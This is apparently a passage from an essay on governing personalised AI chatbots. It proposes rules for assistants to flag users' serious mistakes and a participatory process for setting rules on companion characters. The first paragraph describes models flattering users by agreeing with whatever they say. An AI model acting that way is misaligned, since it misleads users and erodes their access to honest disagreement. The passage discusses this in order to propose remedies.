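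Another problem with personalisation, which no committee can solve in advance, is that a model may flatter its user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can destroy pluralism within a single conversation by agreeing with whatever the user says. A society could then have thousands of differently customised chatbots that never disagree with their users. One remedy is to require every general assistant to point out serious mistakes but let users choose how bluntly it does so, though a chatbot playing a villain in a story would need a looser rule.

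Suppose a site for adults wanted a rule on possessive boyfriend characters. It could publish a draft with its reasons, pay creators and users to discuss it, record their objections and set a date to review the results. It should ask people why they want these characters, not only whether they do, since Li points out that a preference may come from manipulation or addiction. The site should also try to reach people who deleted their accounts because they couldn't stop chatting. A survey on the site would miss these people, who may know more than anyone about what the rule should prevent.
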